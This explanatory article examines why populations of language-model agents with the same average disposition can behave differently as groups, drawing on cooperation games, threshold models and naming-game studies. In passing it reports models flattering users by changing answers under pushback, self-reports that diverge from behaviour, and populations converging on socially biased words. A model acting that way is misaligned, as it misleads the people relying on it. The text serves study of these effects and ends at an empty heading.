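# Mixed populations of AI agents: when the same average disposition leads to different collective outcomes

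## What an average disposition leaves out

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, chooses actions such as sending messages, operating software, placing bids or making moves in a game. Many such agents now act at the same time for different people, and they affect one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI assistants that share an online service with a limit on its traffic. Each assistant can send requests as fast as possible for its own user or hold back, and if too many send at full speed, the service slows down for everyone. How well the service runs depends on the whole population of assistants, which no single user controls.

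People often describe a population of AI agents by an average, such as a 70% cooperation rate. That rate could mean that every agent cooperates 70% of the time, or that 70% of the agents always cooperate and the rest never do. Whether these two populations behave alike as groups depends on the task and on how the agents respond to each other.

A disposition is an agent's tendency to act in a certain way, such as cooperating. An archetype is a recurring type of agent, defined by how it responds to situations and partners. For example, a free rider benefits from others' contributions without contributing, and a conditional cooperator cooperates if enough others do. Composition means which archetypes a population or group contains, and in what shares. In a homogeneous population all agents have the same disposition, while a mixed population contains two or more archetypes. A same-average comparison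 compares populations that have equal average disposition but different composition. Few experiments do this. Researchers far more often add free riders to a group of cooperators and observe the result, but this changes both the average disposition and the composition, so either could explain what happens.

### Where dispositions come from

An agent's default disposition comes from its training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to versions of six open models from before and after the second stage. The later versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied less from run to run on most traits. Agents that run on the same model therefore share some tendencies before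 anyone writes a prompt.

A persona prompt is an instruction that gives a model a personality, role or attitude on top of those defaults. It can be as simple as a number. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) drew a cooperation tendency between 0 and 1 at random for each of their 12 agents and wrote it into the agent's prompt.

Users also shape an agent's disposition when they tell it, in general terms, what to care about. Willis and colleagues imitated this by asking three models for game strategies under one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. They phrased each attitude with four near-synonyms, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for Collective, and "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for Selfish. Each model wrote a plan in ordinary language, then turned it into code that played the game.

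### Prompted averages and measured averages

Each of these methods gives a different quantity to average: the tendency written in the prompts, the score on a questionnaire, or the rate at which agents cooperate in play. The three averages can differ for the same population.

Han and colleagues found a wide gap between what models report about themselves and what they do. When they gave 12 instruction-trained models a persona prompt for agreeableness, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply. Sycophancy, measured by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed, changed little and inconsistently. A persona for self-regulation likewise changed questionnaire scores but barely affected risk-taking in a card game. Without any trait-specific persona, only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those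 matched the direction known from human studies, which is close to chance. The evidence is limited because none of the tasks was a cooperation game and the models were not the kind that reason at length before answering. The largest Qwen model was also an exception, following the human pattern 82% of the time.

Prompted traits do sometimes affect behavior. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated more when their assigned personalities were more agreeable. The correlation was 0.55, which accounts for only about 30% of the variation in cooperation between agents. The effect may also be stronger in one direction. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports large effects from prompts for low agreeableness and little from prompts for high agreeableness, and attributes the difference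 to training that has already made models almost as agreeable as they can be. If so, one very agreeable and one very disagreeable persona do not cancel out.

Among the strategies that Willis and colleagues collected, the same instruction led to different levels of cooperation depending on the model. The researchers ran each strategy against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. In the public goods game, which the next part describes, Collective strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 68% of cases and those from GPT-5.4 Mini in 67%, but those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated in only 39%. The three models' Selfish strategies cooperated in 8%, 9% and 14% of cases, respectively.

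In a group of two Claude and two Gemini agents, the average cooperation rate on these figures is (68 + 14)/2 = 41% if only the Claude agents have the Collective instruction, and (39 + 8)/2 = 23.5% if only the Gemini agents have it. The prompted average is the same in both cases. These rates weight every possible history equally, so they do not predict what the groups would do in live play, but they show that groups with the same prompted average can still behave differently.

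The spread of dispositions can mislead just as the average can. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that assigning diverse personas to agents does not guarantee diverse behaviour. Agents given ten different personas may, in practice, all behave like one archetype.

### Three games

Most of the evidence on mixed populations comes from three social dilemmas, which are games where a choice that benefits the individual can hurt the group.

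In a public goods game, each player either keeps a unit of money or puts it into a common pot, which grows by a factor of k before all n players share it equally. A contributor gets back only k/n of the unit, so an individual earns more by free riding whenever k is smaller than n. The group earns the most when everyone contributes.

In a collective-risk game, if at least m players each give up a unit, the group averts a disaster and every member receives a benefit. If fewer than m do so, the contributors lose their units and get nothing in return. Any contribution beyond the m-th is also wasted.

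In a common-pool game, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, which regrows between rounds. Heavy harvesting gives a player more immediately but leaves less to regrow. In the version Willis and colleagues use, one round of heavy harvesting by everyone empties the stock permanently.

### When the average is enough

The average disposition determines the expected outcome if every agent's behaviour is the same linear function of its disposition, the group outcome is a linear function of total behaviour, and no agent reacts to what the others do.

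Suppose an agent with disposition d cooperates with probability a + b·d, where a and b are the same for all agents. Summing over n agents gives an expected n(a + b·D) cooperators, where D is the average disposition. If the outcome is a linear function of the number of cooperators, its expected value therefore depends on the group's composition only through D. The sum requires the third condition, because without it an agent's probability of cooperating would depend on who else is in the group.

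Unconditional players in a public goods game meet all three. If c of the n players contribute, the pot pays out ck and the other n − c players keep their units, so the total payoff per round is ck + n − c, or n + c(k − 1). Each extra contributor adds k − 1 to the total, no matter which player it is. With four players and k = 2, if each contributes with probability 0.5, the expected number of contributors is two and the expected total is 6. The total is also 6 if two players always contribute and two never do.

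Only the expected total is the same for the two groups. The four randomisers will sometimes produce no contributors and sometimes four, so their total varies between 4 and 8, while the fixed group earns exactly 6 in every round. More generally, if agents act independently, the variance in the number of cooperators is the sum of p(1 − p) over the agents, where p is each agent's probability of cooperating. For a given average p, that sum is largest when all agents share the same p, so, somewhat counterintuitively, the homogeneous group is the most erratic. This matters to someone concerned with the worst round, but not to someone concerned only with the average.

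The first condition requires all the agents to share the same line. In the Claude and Gemini example, changing the instruction from Selfish to Collective raised cooperation by 60 points in one model and 25 in the other, so it mattered which model received which instruction.

### The representative individual

Economists have long debated whether an average can stand in for a population. Macroeconomic models commonly replace all the consumers in an economy with one "representative" consumer, whose choices stand for everyone's combined choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this practice is indefensible for four reasons. First, theory does not guarantee that the sum of many individuals behaves like an individual. Second, even if one consumer fits the totals, that consumer may respond to a policy change differently from the people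 it replaces, because policies affect people differently. Third, the representative can prefer situation A to situation B when every person in the economy prefers B to A. Fourth, when such a model fails a test, economists do not know whether the theory of behaviour or the assumption of a single agent was wrong. Hartley (1996), in *Retrospectives*, traces the complaint back to the critics of Alfred Marshall's "representative firm".

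Kirman cites Thomas Stoker's finding that the shortcut makes some sense when individuals base their decisions only on economy-wide variables, or when all individuals have the same marginal reactions. The second condition is the same-line requirement.

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, later proved a sharper version. Let V(x; a) be the utility that a person of type a gets from an allocation x. They show that the weighted average of everyone's utilities can equal the utility of one representative person who receives the average allocation only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a). This means a person's type can add a constant to their utility, but each additional unit must be worth the same to everyone, however much they already have. Nearly all the utility functions that economists use violate this condition. The theorem is about utility, so it applies to the conduct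 of software agents only by analogy. It suggests that averaging is safe when everything is linear and differences between individuals only shift the line up or down.

Kirman did not conclude that variety always makes trouble, and some of the results he reviews point the other way.

### Curved responses

Suppose that agents cooperate only if their disposition is above 0.6. In a population where every agent is at 0.5, none cooperate. A population split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 has the same average, but half of its agents cooperate. If the cut-off is 0.4 instead, every agent in the first population cooperates, and still only half of those in the second. The average alone therefore can't show which population will cooperate more, and whether mixing helps depends on the cut-off.

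A smooth response curve produces a milder version of the same effect. If agents cooperate with probability d², a curve that bends upwards, the population at 0.5 cooperates 25% of the time and the split population cooperates (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 34% of the time. Under a square-root curve, which bends downwards, the figures are about 71% and 67%. By Jensen's inequality, spreading agents out around the same average disposition raises the average response where the curve bends upwards and lowers it where the curve bends downwards.

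Even small differences between agents matter near a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.6, a population at 0.59 never cooperates, while one split evenly between 0.57 and 0.61 cooperates half the time. Similarly, Kirman reports from his work with Koch that the combined demand of consumers with identical preferences and almost identical incomes can take practically any shape. Making individuals more alike therefore does not by itself make it safe to model them as one representative consumer.

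Some real models respond in steps, at least to a cue that researchers can vary by degrees. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. They told each model how similar it was to its partner, from 0% to 100% in increments of ten points, and collected ten decisions for each setting. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B jumped sharply to full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 climbed over several increments. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose to 70% cooperation at 80% similarity, then fell back to zero. These results make a linear response look like a poor default assumption, but they do not show that a population's composition affects its collective outcome. The experiment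 varied similarity to the partner, not the model's own disposition, and did not compare populations.

If agents switch behavior at a cut-off and all share the same one, a small change in the prompt or the payoffs can flip them all at once. If their cut-offs differ, they switch at different points and the total changes gradually. Kirman traces this observation to the nineteenth-century economist Cournot, who noted that erratic individual demand can add up to smooth market demand if the individuals differ enough.

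### Group thresholds

The second condition fails wherever a group needs a minimum number of contributors, as in the collective-risk game. Four agents who each cooperate with probability 0.5 have the same average behaviour as two constant cooperators and two constant defectors, and every agent's behaviour is a straight-line function of its disposition. The mixed group always has exactly two cooperators. The other group's choices are like four coin flips, with 16 equally likely outcomes. Two agents cooperate in 6 of these, three in 4 and four in 1, so at least two cooperate in 11 of the 16 and at least three in 5.

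The table also shows the expected total payoff, assuming that each player who does not contribute keeps one unit and that each of the four players receives two units if the group reaches its threshold.

| Contributors needed | Four agents at probability 0.5 | Two constant cooperators and two constant defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reached with probability 15/16; total 9.5 | always reached; total 10 |
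| 2 | reached with probability 11/16; total 7.5 | always reached; total 10 |
| 3 | reached with probability 5/16; total 4.5 | never reached; total 2 |
| 4 | reached with probability 1/16; total 2.5 | never reached; total 2 |

The fixed group always produces exactly two contributors, so it succeeds every time the task needs two and fails every time it needs three, whereas the randomisers sometimes reach three. The gap in success rates is widest when the threshold is close to the average number of contributors, and in large groups it almost disappears at other thresholds. A group of 100 randomisers reaches a threshold of 50 about 54% of the time, while a group of 50 constant cooperators and 50 constant defectors always reaches it. The randomisers reach a threshold of 40 about 98% of the time and a threshold of 60 about 3% of the time, close to the fixed group's 100% and 0%.

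The example depends on somebody having chosen the four agents. Suppose instead that groups are drawn at random from a large population of half constant cooperators and half constant defectors. Each member is then a cooperator with probability 0.5, independently of the others, so the number who cooperate has the same distribution as in a group of randomisers. Across many groups, 11/16 reach a threshold of two and 5/16 reach a threshold of three. A one-round test on random groups cannot distinguish the two populations, however many groups the tester runs.

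The difference appears only over repeated rounds, and only if groups stay together. If groups play 20 rounds with a threshold of two, those in both populations succeed in 13.75 rounds on average. Nearly every group of randomisers succeeds in close to that many rounds. In the mixed population, 11 in 16 groups succeed in all 20 rounds and 5 in 16 fail in all 20, because a group that starts with too few cooperators never gets another. The chance that a group of randomisers fails in all 20 rounds is less than one in ten billion.

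Even the average outcomes differ when one round affects the next. Suppose a single failure ends the game. After two rounds, 11/16 of the mixed groups (about 69%) are still playing, compared with (11/16)² of the groups of randomisers (about 47%). The common-pool game works this way because a ruined stock stays ruined.

### Copying and reacting

Repeated rounds also allow payoff-based imitation, in which agents, or the people who run them, copy those who earn more, so the population's composition can change over time. In the public goods example with k = 2, both populations earned a total of 6. The randomisers each expect 1.5 per round, while in the fixed group the contributors get 1 and the free riders get 2. If users in the fixed group compare earnings, some of those with contributors will switch to free riders, and a population that began at an average of one half will move towards free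 riding. In the homogeneous population, luck may make one agent richer than another, but copying that agent changes nothing because they all have the same disposition.

The slide is not certain, because a contributor in a group of four contributors earns 2, while a free rider among free riders earns only 1. Comparisons between groups can therefore favour cooperation even when comparisons within each group favour free riding. Willis and colleagues simulate this contest with an explicit formula for imitation. Kirman had earlier seen promise in models of this type, in which people meet and imitate the more successful, changing the share of people who use each strategy. He considered such models a better foundation for economics than the representative consumer.

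Agents can also change their behaviour without changing type, because they respond to what others do. Willis and colleagues use a family of simple reference strategies that cooperate in the first round, and afterwards only if at least a fixed number of opponents cooperated in the round before. In four-player public goods games, the Collective strategies from Gemini lay closest to the strictest version, which requires all three opponents to have cooperated, while those from Claude and GPT lay closer to the version that requires only one.

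In a group of three lenient agents and one free rider, three of the four cooperate in the first round. Each conditional cooperator sees two cooperating opponents, which is enough for it to keep cooperating, so the group stays at 75% cooperation indefinitely. If the three agents are strict instead, the first round looks the same, but two cooperating opponents are not enough, and nobody cooperates from the second round on. With k = 2, the group's total payoff falls from 7 per round to 4. An observer who measured dispositions in the first round would have recorded the same average for both groups.

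Muralidharan and colleagues found real models adjusting to each other in this way, although less abruptly. Their agents played public goods games in groups of four for 20 rounds, contributing between 0 and 10 each round. After each round, agents privately reported what they thought members typically contribute and what members ought to contribute, and these reports were included in the next round's prompt. Across four small models, agents raised their next contribution by about 0.17 for each unit it had fallen below what they thought typical, and by 0.21 for each unit below what they thought right. Part of these increases can be chance, since an unusually low contribution tends to be followed by a higher one anyway. When groups could talk, the agents' estimates of the typical contribution also converged, with the standard deviation falling from 0.85 in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the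 last three. Every run drew the agents' initial prompted tendencies from the same full range of 0 to 1, so the experiment does not compare different mixes at a fixed average.

In the worked example, all three conditional cooperators had the same requirement. If requirements differ, one agent's move can satisfy the next agent's requirement, and so on through a crowd. The average requirement then gives little idea of where the process will stop.

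## Threshold crowds and committed minorities

The classic account of such chains is a sociology paper, Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It models people who face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to join a riot, go on strike, adopt contraception or walk out of a dull lecture. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter calls someone with a threshold of 0, who will act alone, an instigator.

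Someone's threshold reflects all their reasons for and against acting, including political conviction and the risk of arrest. It describes what they will do, which may differ from what they approve of. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing was right but joined in once others had, because they would have lost status by refusing. An observer who saw the whole group steal would wrongly conclude that its members approved.

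### One person in a hundred

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins once there is one rioter, the person with threshold 2 joins once there are two, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one rioter because nobody else will join after only one person. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

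The replacement raises the average threshold slightly, from 49.5 to 49.51. Lowering the threshold of 3 to 2 as well brings it back to exactly 49.5. The crowd now has one person at 0, three at 2 and one at each number from 4 to 99, and still only one person riots.

In another crowd with this average, fifty people have a threshold of 0 and fifty have a threshold of 99, and only the first fifty riot. In the most uniform of these crowds, fifty people have a threshold of 49 and fifty have a threshold of 50, and nobody riots. An average of 49.5 is therefore compatible with 0, 1, 50 or 100 rioters.

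### Where a cascade stops

Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. If 60% have joined, the rioters in the next period are all the people with thresholds of 60% or less. In general, r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops at the first share r for which F(r) = r, when everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. On a graph, this is where the curve F first meets the diagonal. The process always stops because nobody leaves the riot in this version of the model.

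In the original crowd, n rioters satisfy the thresholds of n + 1 people, so each step recruits one more person until all 100 are rioting. The altered crowd has the same average threshold, but the instigator alone satisfies nobody else's threshold, so the riot stops at one person. Two rioters would satisfy the thresholds of four people, four would satisfy those of five, and so on up to 100. If one of the three people with a threshold of 2 joined by accident, everyone else would follow.

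Accidents of this kind can make a crowd easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who is present. In the altered crowd, for example, the gap at 1 might no longer break the chain if people sometimes acted below their thresholds. This is relevant to language-model agents because developers usually run them with some randomness in their output.

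### The same mean with a wider spread

Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds are normally distributed around a mean of 25 rather than evenly spaced, and varied only the standard deviation. When it is small, almost nobody acts. The final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six as the standard deviation approaches 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100. As the standard deviation increases further, the number falls towards 50, because eventually half the thresholds lie below 0 and half above 100.

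The jump occurs because participation stops growing where the curve F first meets the diagonal, at F(r) = r. Below the critical spread, they meet at a low level of participation. A wider spread puts more people at very low thresholds, which lifts that part of the curve. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it only touches the diagonal, and beyond that participation grows until nearly everyone has joined. Solving F(r) = r gives about 4% participation at a standard deviation of 12 and nearly 100% at 12.5.

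The average is almost the same throughout this comparison. It changes only because people with thresholds below 0 behave as if their threshold were 0, which raises the effective average by about 0.1 at the critical spread. This small increase should discourage joining, so it cannot explain the jump.

Chance can have similar effects even if the population stays the same. Granovetter imagines a city with evenly spaced thresholds where crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of the crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody who would join a lone rioter. Over half therefore end with at most one rioter, although a crowd that matched the city exactly would riot in full. If a tester draws a single group of agents from a large population, the result likewise depends on which agents happen to be drawn.

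The model also needs accurate thresholds, which are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter reports a test by David Dozier on the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When the estimates explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, ordinary regression without thresholds predicted adoption better than the threshold model. When they explained more than half, the threshold model did far better, although Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the period in question.

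The basic model is also limited because everyone in it responds equally to everyone else. In simulations where people gave their friends' actions extra weight, the evenly spaced crowd most often ended with one rioter instead of 100.

### How language models settle on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied a similar process with the naming game, in which agents try to choose the same name as a partner. The standard population had 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from the same list of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent then saw its partner's choice. An agent's prompt listed its score and its last five interactions, but did not mention a wider population or the goal of agreeing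 on a common name.

Matches were rare at first. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, then one spread rapidly until every agent used it. Populations of three of the four models agreed by round 15, while those of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed.

Some letters won far more often than others, whereas interchangeable letters would have won equally often. The clearest test offered only two letters, Q and M. With no history in the prompt, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

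The bias comes from how the model responds to an agent's past interactions. After one interaction, an agent almost always keeps a name that matched and drops one that did not, so choices remain balanced overall. By the third interaction, some agents have mixed records, and the model responds differently when the two names in a record are swapped. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M chooses M next 85% of the time. With the names swapped, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. This brings M to about 56% of third choices, so agents meet it more often, match on it more often and use it even more.

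The tilt varied by model. M won all 40 runs with Llama 3 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2, but only 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so this pair of letters provides only weak evidence of a collective bias in Claude.

All four models started with almost the same average disposition, choosing each letter close to 50% of the time. Every population was homogeneous, so composition cannot explain why their outcomes differed. The average first choice does not show how agents respond to what they have seen, just as a first-round cooperation rate does not distinguish strict conditional cooperators from lenient ones.

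Critics argued that such results are indistinguishable from data leakage, in which models draw on what they read about the game in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the critics' account of how agents settle on a word overlooks the unequal success of different names and the effects of committed minorities. In the original experiments, the researchers had also tried two other prompts and replaced the letters with random six-character strings, and a collective bias still appeared. Memorised names are therefore unlikely to explain the bias, though a model might still recognise the game itself.

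### Committed minorities

A committed agent sticks to one choice whatever the others do, which makes it a permanent instigator in a threshold model. The number of committed agents needed to move a crowd depends on how everyone else's thresholds are distributed. Suppose a share c of a large crowd is committed and the rest have normally distributed thresholds with Granovetter's mean of 25%. His equation becomes r(t + 1) = c + (1 − c)F(r(t)). The table gives the smallest committed share that brings in nearly everyone.

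| Standard deviation of the others' thresholds | Share acting with no committed members | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | almost 0% | 13% |
| 10 | about 1% | 4% |
| 12 | about 4% | 0.4% |
| 12.5 | nearly 100% | none |

The uncommitted members have the same average threshold in every row. In this example, a population of near-identical agents is much harder to tip than a varied one, where a few committed members can start a chain reaction through the agents with low thresholds.

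To test committed minorities, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, so that the whole population agreed on it, then introduced agents that always played the other. Everyone switched if there were enough committed agents; otherwise the population stayed divided.

| Model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
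|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

M took more committed agents to overturn than Q in all but the Claude populations, which fits M's advantage when populations start from scratch. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any outside pressure, and Llama 2 populations kept M until a two-thirds majority of agents opposed it. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical predictions of a tipping point between 10% and 40%, and an experiment with people that found one at about 25%.

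The Llama 3 figures are not strictly comparable with the others, because those agents had a memory of only three interactions and the researchers ran three trials instead of ten. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may have different tipping points.

Like most language-model studies of mixed populations, these experiments change the average disposition as well as the composition. When five of 24 agents are committed to a new letter, the population's average tendency to play that letter rises from about zero to at least 21%. Ashery and colleagues did not compare this population with one that has the same average, in which every agent plays the new letter 21% of the time. Such studies are therefore weaker evidence than Granovetter's model on whether composition matters at a fixed average, although his crowds are hypothetical.

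### Group size

The number of agents can change the outcome even if the average disposition and the composition of the population stay the same. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in the naming game with two words. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in any of 1,365 memory states. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either word in every state, which would be impossible with a human crowd. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations far larger than it was practical to run directly.

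They tested four models on 11 word pairs, chosen because earlier work had found them sensitive to social bias. In populations of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one they lacked, and sometimes reversed one. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents from all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but populations of Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 converged on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 converged on "his".

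Larger populations were more predictable. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but three-agent groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in practically all. A few chance matches early on can decide the result in a small group, but they largely cancel out in a large one, where the small bias in how agents respond to their histories decides it instead. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size can also change the direction of the bias. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more.

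Flint and colleagues explain the large populations with a mean-field analysis, which treats a population as infinitely large and tracks only the share of agents in each state. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term counts agents leaving memory k, and the sum counts agents arriving. A population can settle where the two balance, which is the counterpart of Granovetter's F(r) = r. For most models and word pairs, the balance points are full agreement on one word or the other. Sometimes only agreement on the favoured word is stable, so any disturbance moves the population away from agreement on the other word. In other cases both are stable, but a population whose agents start with empty memories ends up agreeing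 on the favoured word.

The mean-field analysis works poorly for small groups because it leaves out chance. It would predict "African" every time for GPT-4o, yet 40% of the three-agent groups chose "White". It does explain why large Llama populations never agreed on "less" versus "more" or "old" versus "young", by showing that consensus is not fully stable on either word in each pair. The older theoretical naming game, where each agent has a fixed bias, fails more broadly because it can only amplify existing preferences and cannot produce the new and reversed ones that appear with language models.

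Flint and colleagues used a single model in each population and let any agent meet any other, so they did not test mixing. But their results mean that comparisons of populations with the same average disposition should hold group size fixed, and that a result from ten agents may not carry over to a thousand.

### Resilient cooperators in societies of five

A committed agent in the naming game never adapts, but most cooperative agents respond to how the agents around them behave. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) placed cooperative agents in societies of five that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each episode, every pair played ten rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Agents saw anonymous records of earlier episodes, so they could learn how the society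 behaved but could not recognise individuals.

All five agents ran on the same model, but the researchers prompted some to act as "resilient cooperators", which meant cooperating by default, retaliating mildly and temporarily after a defection, and not exploiting the final rounds. The rest received no persona. The researchers compared societies with no resilient cooperators, two (40%) and five (100%). They recorded the round in which each agent first defected against each partner, using round 11 if it never did.

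Two resilient cooperators affected the other agents differently depending on the model. With three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the other agents cooperated about 9 percentage points more than agents in a society with no resilient cooperators, and first defected 0.6 rounds later. With two ordinary instruction-tuned models, they cooperated 10 points less and first defected 1.4 rounds earlier.

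Individual models differed widely within these groups. In the reasoning group, the first defection came 1.3 rounds later for Qwen3-8B and 0.5 rounds later for a small DeepSeek model, but its timing barely changed for Olmo. The instruction-tuned group's earlier defection was almost entirely due to Gemma, which first defected 2.9 rounds earlier, while Llama's timing did not change. The timing is also a noisy measure because, as Jung and colleagues note, these agents often defect sporadically, whereas people in such games tend to cooperate for a while and then stop.

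The resilient cooperators changed too. They cooperated less and defected earlier in the mixed society than in a society of only resilient cooperators. The first defection came one round earlier for Qwen and 6.5 rounds earlier for Gemma.

Adding resilient cooperators also raises the average prompted cooperativeness, so the experiment does not compare populations with the same average. A suitable control would give all five agents a weaker cooperative prompt with the same average effect. The results can still show whether cooperation rises in proportion to the share of resilient cooperators. If agents behaved the same whoever else was in their society, the mixed society's cooperation rate would lie 40% of the way from the rate with no resilient cooperators to the rate with only resilient cooperators. Weighting the reported changes in the two types by 60% and 40% puts Qwen about 7 points above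 that rate, and Olmo 4, Llama 9 and Gemma 15 points below it. DeepSeek falls within a point of it, but only because two changes cancel out. In the mixed society, its agents without the persona cooperated 12 points more and its resilient cooperators 19 points less.

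## Altruistic, selfish and punishing agents around shared goods

The resilient cooperators in those societies of five got their disposition from a prompt. Earlier research on mixed populations used reinforcement learners, programs that start with no knowledge of a game and learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. These programs cannot read a persona prompt, so researchers have to build a disposition into the reward.

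McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation, a concept from social psychology for how someone prefers to divide outcomes between themselves and others. Their agents were small neural networks without language, so the work is now mostly of historical interest, but it does include a comparison of populations with the same average disposition.

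### A target angle

Suppose a graph shows an agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the other group members on the vertical axis. A line from the origin to the agent's point makes an angle with the horizontal axis:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

At 0° the agent has all the reward, at 45° it has as much as the others have on average, and at 90° it has none. An agent's social value orientation is the angle it aims for, θ*. The agent learns to maximise

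U = r − w·|θ* − θ|,

where r is its own reward and w is the weight on missing the target. An agent with a target of 45° loses utility when it earns less than the others, and also when it earns more. Own reward still counts for a pure altruist, whose target is 90°, because r stays in the formula.

McKee and colleagues trained these agents on two games in which five players move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect. In HarvestPatch, a common-pool game, apples grow in separate patches at a rate that depends on how many are left nearby, and whoever collects the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. In Cleanup, a public goods game, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it. In both games, agents can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from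 the agent it hits.

Each population had 30 agents, with five drawn for each episode. In a homogeneous population, all agents had the same target angle, either 0°, 45° or 90°, and there were four populations for each angle and game. In a mixed population, the targets came from a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. There were 16 mixed populations for each mean and game.

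### The same average at 45 degrees

The table shows the total reward after training, with standard deviations in brackets, and an equality score that is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Average target | Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | homogeneous | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
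| 15° | mixed | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 |
| 30° | mixed | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 |
| 45° | homogeneous | 665.9 (52.4) | 0.97 | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| 45° | mixed | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
| 60° | mixed | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
| 75° | mixed | 1167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 | 1938.5 (560.6) | 0.87 |
| 90° | homogeneous | 1552.7 (248.2) | 0.29 | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |

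Both mixed and homogeneous populations exist only at 45°. The mixed ones earned about 15% more in HarvestPatch, but this is weak evidence that mixing helps. There are only four homogeneous populations, so one unusual training run could shift their average, and the mixed populations' standard deviation is more than twice the gap between the two averages. A t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.15, so chance could easily explain the difference.

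In Cleanup, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the difference hardly matters in practice because both kinds of population failed to keep the river clean. They earned totals of 1.1 and 6.3 points across five agents over 1,000 steps, compared with more than 1,900 for the mixed populations at 75°.

The agents in the mixed populations also varied only moderately. Even with the widest spread, about 95% of the agents in a population centred on 45° had targets between 23° and 67°. The comparison with identical agents therefore cannot show how a half-and-half mix of egoists and altruists would behave.

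### When everyone is an altruist

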